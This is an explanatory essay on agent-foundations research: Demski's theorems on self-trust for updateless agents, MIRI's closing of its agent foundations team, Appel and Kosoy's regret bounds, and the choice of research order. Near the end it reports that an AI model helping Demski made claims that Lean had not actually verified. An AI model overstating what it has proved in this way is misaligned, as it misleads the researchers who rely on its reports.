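Earlier research on this problem studied agents that must prove their actions are good. Such an agent would like to prove, for every statement *P*, that if its successor proves *P*, then *P* is true. But if the successor uses the same proof system, Löb's theorem implies that the agent could then prove *P* itself, so it could prove every statement, including false ones. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong observed that this obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he didn't show that they would trust themselves. Demski and colleagues prove some basic results about self-trust for updateless agents.

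Their simplest theorem is about an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. It assumes that the world is fair, meaning that only the agent's behaviour affects its utility *u*:

$$\mathbb{E}(u\mid\pi)=\mathbb{E}(u\mid\mathrm{eff}(\pi))$$

Here $\pi$ is any policy, including one that rewrites the agent, and $\mathrm{eff}(\pi)$ is the policy that behaves identically without rewriting, so rewriting never has a strict advantage. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision and has no later decision to trust.

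An agent that chooses its response to each observation separately can fail to coordinate with itself. In one example, it presses a red or a green button, forgets which one it pressed, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second try. Pressing green both times pays 10 dollars, red both times pays 5, and one of each pays nothing. If the agent thinks its other press is green with probability *q*, it values green at $10q$ and red at $5(1-q)$, so it presses red whenever *q* is below 1/3. This agent would have a reason to rewrite itself, so the theorems have to assume that such cases don't occur.

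Under the most informative theorem, the agent can trust its later decisions without predicting them, as long as it knows it will follow its own decision rule. But it must estimate the value of a later choice as well as it could if it already knew that choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They call their results sketches and attribute this weakness to the unsolved problems of embedded agency and limited computing power. They hope a modified form of logical induction will help, because the existing form does not support a satisfactory updateless agent.

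These theorems keep parts of the Cartesian model. The fairness assumption excludes Soares's game, in which Omega inspects the robot's registers. Unlike AIXI, the agent has beliefs about its own policy, but that policy is still a function from a fixed set of observations to a fixed set of actions.

A second paper, *Communication & Trust*, comes closer to the case of the damaged circuit board. In *understanding trust project update*, from January 2026, Demski calls the paper an incremental improvement. The first paper had a separate class of self-modifying actions whose effects were known and certain. In the second, the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its computation.

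Demski has since simplified the problem in other ways. According to MATS's *Abram Demski*, a description of his research for a mentoring programme, he now gives less priority to perfecting decision theory. He models the progress of human science and philosophy as one logical inductor and the progress of AI as another, and asks when the first should trust the second. In *What comes with cheap math?*, his 2026 account of this project, he admits that the setup takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and ignores self-fulfilling prophecies, but he accepts "some simplifications at first for the sake of progress". His reason is close to Kosoy's for starting with the simplest model, though he has not returned to AIXI.

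### The end of MIRI's agent foundations team

By then Demski no longer worked at MIRI. MIRI (2024) announced in June that its agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers. As AI advanced, Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become "increasingly pessimistic about this type of work yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". MIRI's leaders considered changing the team's focus or sponsoring it as an independent group with its own restricted funding, but decided against both.

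Demski (2024) wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. A member of MIRI's communications team later wrote that MIRI still did some alignment research, though much less than before.

MIRI gave lack of time as its reason. It did not say that embedded agency was the wrong problem, or that researchers should have begun with Cartesian agents. The same doubt about time applies to any theory that may take decades, including Kosoy's, although MIRI has also helped fund her work.

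### Regret bounds for sets of distributions

Kosoy's programme has produced more precise theorems about learning. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) study an agent that chooses an action in each round, receives an observation and calculates its reward. Each hypothesis assigns every action a convex set of probability distributions over observations. The environment may select any distribution from that set, and its selection may depend on earlier rounds. They define regret as in earlier infra-Bayesian work.

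Their method adapts the decision-estimation coefficient, which other researchers had introduced to measure how hard a class of hypotheses is to learn. A good choice should either earn nearly the best reward or provide evidence that separates the hypotheses. For ordinary hypotheses, one version of the coefficient is

$$\min_{p}\max_{M}\Big\{\max_a f^M(a)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}f^M(a)\ \Big|\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}D_H^2\big(\bar M(a),M(a)\big)\le\varepsilon^2\Big\}$$

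where *p* gives the agent's probability of taking each action, $\bar M$ is its current estimate of the environment, *M* is a rival hypothesis, and $f^M(a)$ is the expected reward of action *a* if *M* is true. $D_H$, the Hellinger distance, measures how much two distributions differ. The condition after the bar picks out the rivals that the agent could hardly distinguish from its estimate if it acted according to *p*. The agent chooses *p* to keep its regret small in case one of them is true.

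Suppose the robot estimates that each button gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, while under a rival hypothesis the probability is still 0.5 for the left button but 0.9 for the right. If the robot presses only left, it can't distinguish the two, and it loses an average of 0.4 per press if the rival is true. The squared distance between their predictions for the right button is about 0.106. With $\varepsilon^2=0.01$, pressing right one time in ten is enough to distinguish the rival from the robot's estimate.

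When hypotheses are sets, the comparison has to be one-sided. A hypothesis that the left button pays with probability between 0.3 and 0.9 can produce anything that a fixed probability of 0.5 can, but the reverse isn't true. Appel and Kosoy therefore measure how close the agent's estimate comes to fitting inside the rival hypothesis's set. They also make the cutoff gradual, because with a sharp one their proof would give no guarantee for rival hypotheses just beyond it.

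For problems with *S* states, *A* actions and *T* episodes of length *H*, one result gives a regret bound of order $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$, compared with $H^2\sqrt[3]{SAT^2}$ before, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the number of episodes increases a millionfold, the new bound grows about a thousandfold and the old one ten-thousandfold. The general upper and lower bounds do not match, but they are close enough to determine which classes of hypotheses allow regret to grow no faster than *T* raised to some power below 1. The algorithm is not computationally efficient.

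These bounds provide a rate of learning and a guarantee about rewards, both of which Kosoy found missing from logical induction. They also address nonrealizability, one of the reasons for studying embedded agents. But the environment in the theorem can only determine observations and can't alter the algorithm that selects actions, so the theorem doesn't cover a robot with a third button that damages the robot's circuit board.

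The result also shows how fast the programme moves. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (April 2023), Kosoy listed an infra-Bayesian version of another measure of learning difficulty as an open problem. She later added a note that she and Appel had done even better. She announced the physicalist theory in November 2021, the paper on linear bandits in May 2024 and the new regret bounds in April 2025. In 2023 she judged progress "pretty good" for the hours spent and knew of no obstacle that cast doubt on the whole programme, but found it much harder to say whether a solution would arrive in time.

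### Why output is weak evidence

The Cartesian approach has produced sharper theorems, but the groups working on both approaches are tiny. In an undated funding request, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy asks for money to hire a third researcher to join her and Appel. They had spent about 400,000 dollars in the previous year. The request raised nothing. Demski had four mentees in spring 2025, two of whom became co-authors of *Understanding Trust*. In groups this small, one good idea or one departure can determine which approach looks more productive.

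The two camps also work on different problems. Learning theorists already agree on what a regret bound is and have earlier bounds to improve. Researchers who start with embedded agents must first find the definitions, as Garrabrant did with Cartesian frames and factored sets, and this may produce few theorems even when it goes well. Credit is also hard to divide between the camps, since reflective oracles, for example, came from AIXI's critics at MIRI.

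### Going in order when time is short

Suppose studying Cartesian agents takes $c$ years and developing a theory of embedded agents then takes another $e$, whereas starting directly with embedded agents would take $d$. Studying Cartesian agents first is faster only if $c+e<d$. If there is a deadline, the choice depends on which approach is more likely to finish before it. Nobody can reliably estimate these times or probabilities.

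The order also determines what is left undone if time runs out. In April 2026, Kosoy still planned to develop the physicalist theory last, so the part about agents inside the world would be missing. Starting with the hardest case risks producing nothing provable. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff wrote about the Löb obstacle in 2013, and twelve years later the theorems about trust still need assumptions that their authors call too strong.

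Years of work on Cartesian agents may also get researchers into the habit of treating a fixed set of actions as basic because their proofs need one. The history supports this worry only slightly. Garrabrant and Kosoy both started with a Cartesian function and later built theories that did not take it for granted. Kosoy did return to Cartesian bandits after publishing the physicalist theory, but perhaps only because those were the problems she could solve.

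Yudkowsky and Soares lost confidence that the theory would be ready in time, but Kosoy told Petillo in 2023 that dangerous AI was probably still several decades away. She made that estimate before the AI systems Demski now uses for mathematics existed, and she may have changed it since. She also argued that policies to delay dangerous AI only provide more time, and that developing theory is the most important use of that time. This argument doesn't depend on her estimate, but it supports work on embedded agents as much as work on Cartesian ones.

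When time is limited, the best argument for starting with Cartesian agents is that more people can work at once. Soares has argued that adding researchers to an alignment programme doesn't help much. Kosoy replies that hers has many "shovel-ready" problems that people can attack in parallel, and several involve extending a known theorem to a new setting. Demski's project needs a rarer combination of skills. MATS describes a candidate's suitability as roughly philosophical skill times mathematical skill, because someone with only mathematical skill may struggle to see which assumptions and theorems are useful. But parallel problems save time only if there are people to work on them, and Kosoy told Petillo that the main bottleneck was a shortage of theorists.

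AI systems might make up for part of that shortage. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a challenge held that February, which gave entrants a week to get AI models to solve ten research-level questions. Demski has used AI, mostly Claude Opus 4.8, in his work on trust between logical inductors, and asked it to check everything in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. He feels he can now "just keep going and keep making progress", but can't confidently say this is faster than working without AI. He had not yet read the Lean proofs himself, and several times he found large gaps between the AI's claims and what Lean had verified.

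Demski thinks human judgement is still the bottleneck, because Lean can check a proof but not whether the mathematics is a good model of the world. He doesn't say whether this changes the order in which researchers should work, but if he is right, automation should help most with problems that already have clear definitions, such as the open question of whether an efficient algorithm can match Appel and Kosoy's rate. The Cartesian stage would then take less time, but people would still have to find the right definitions for embedded agents.
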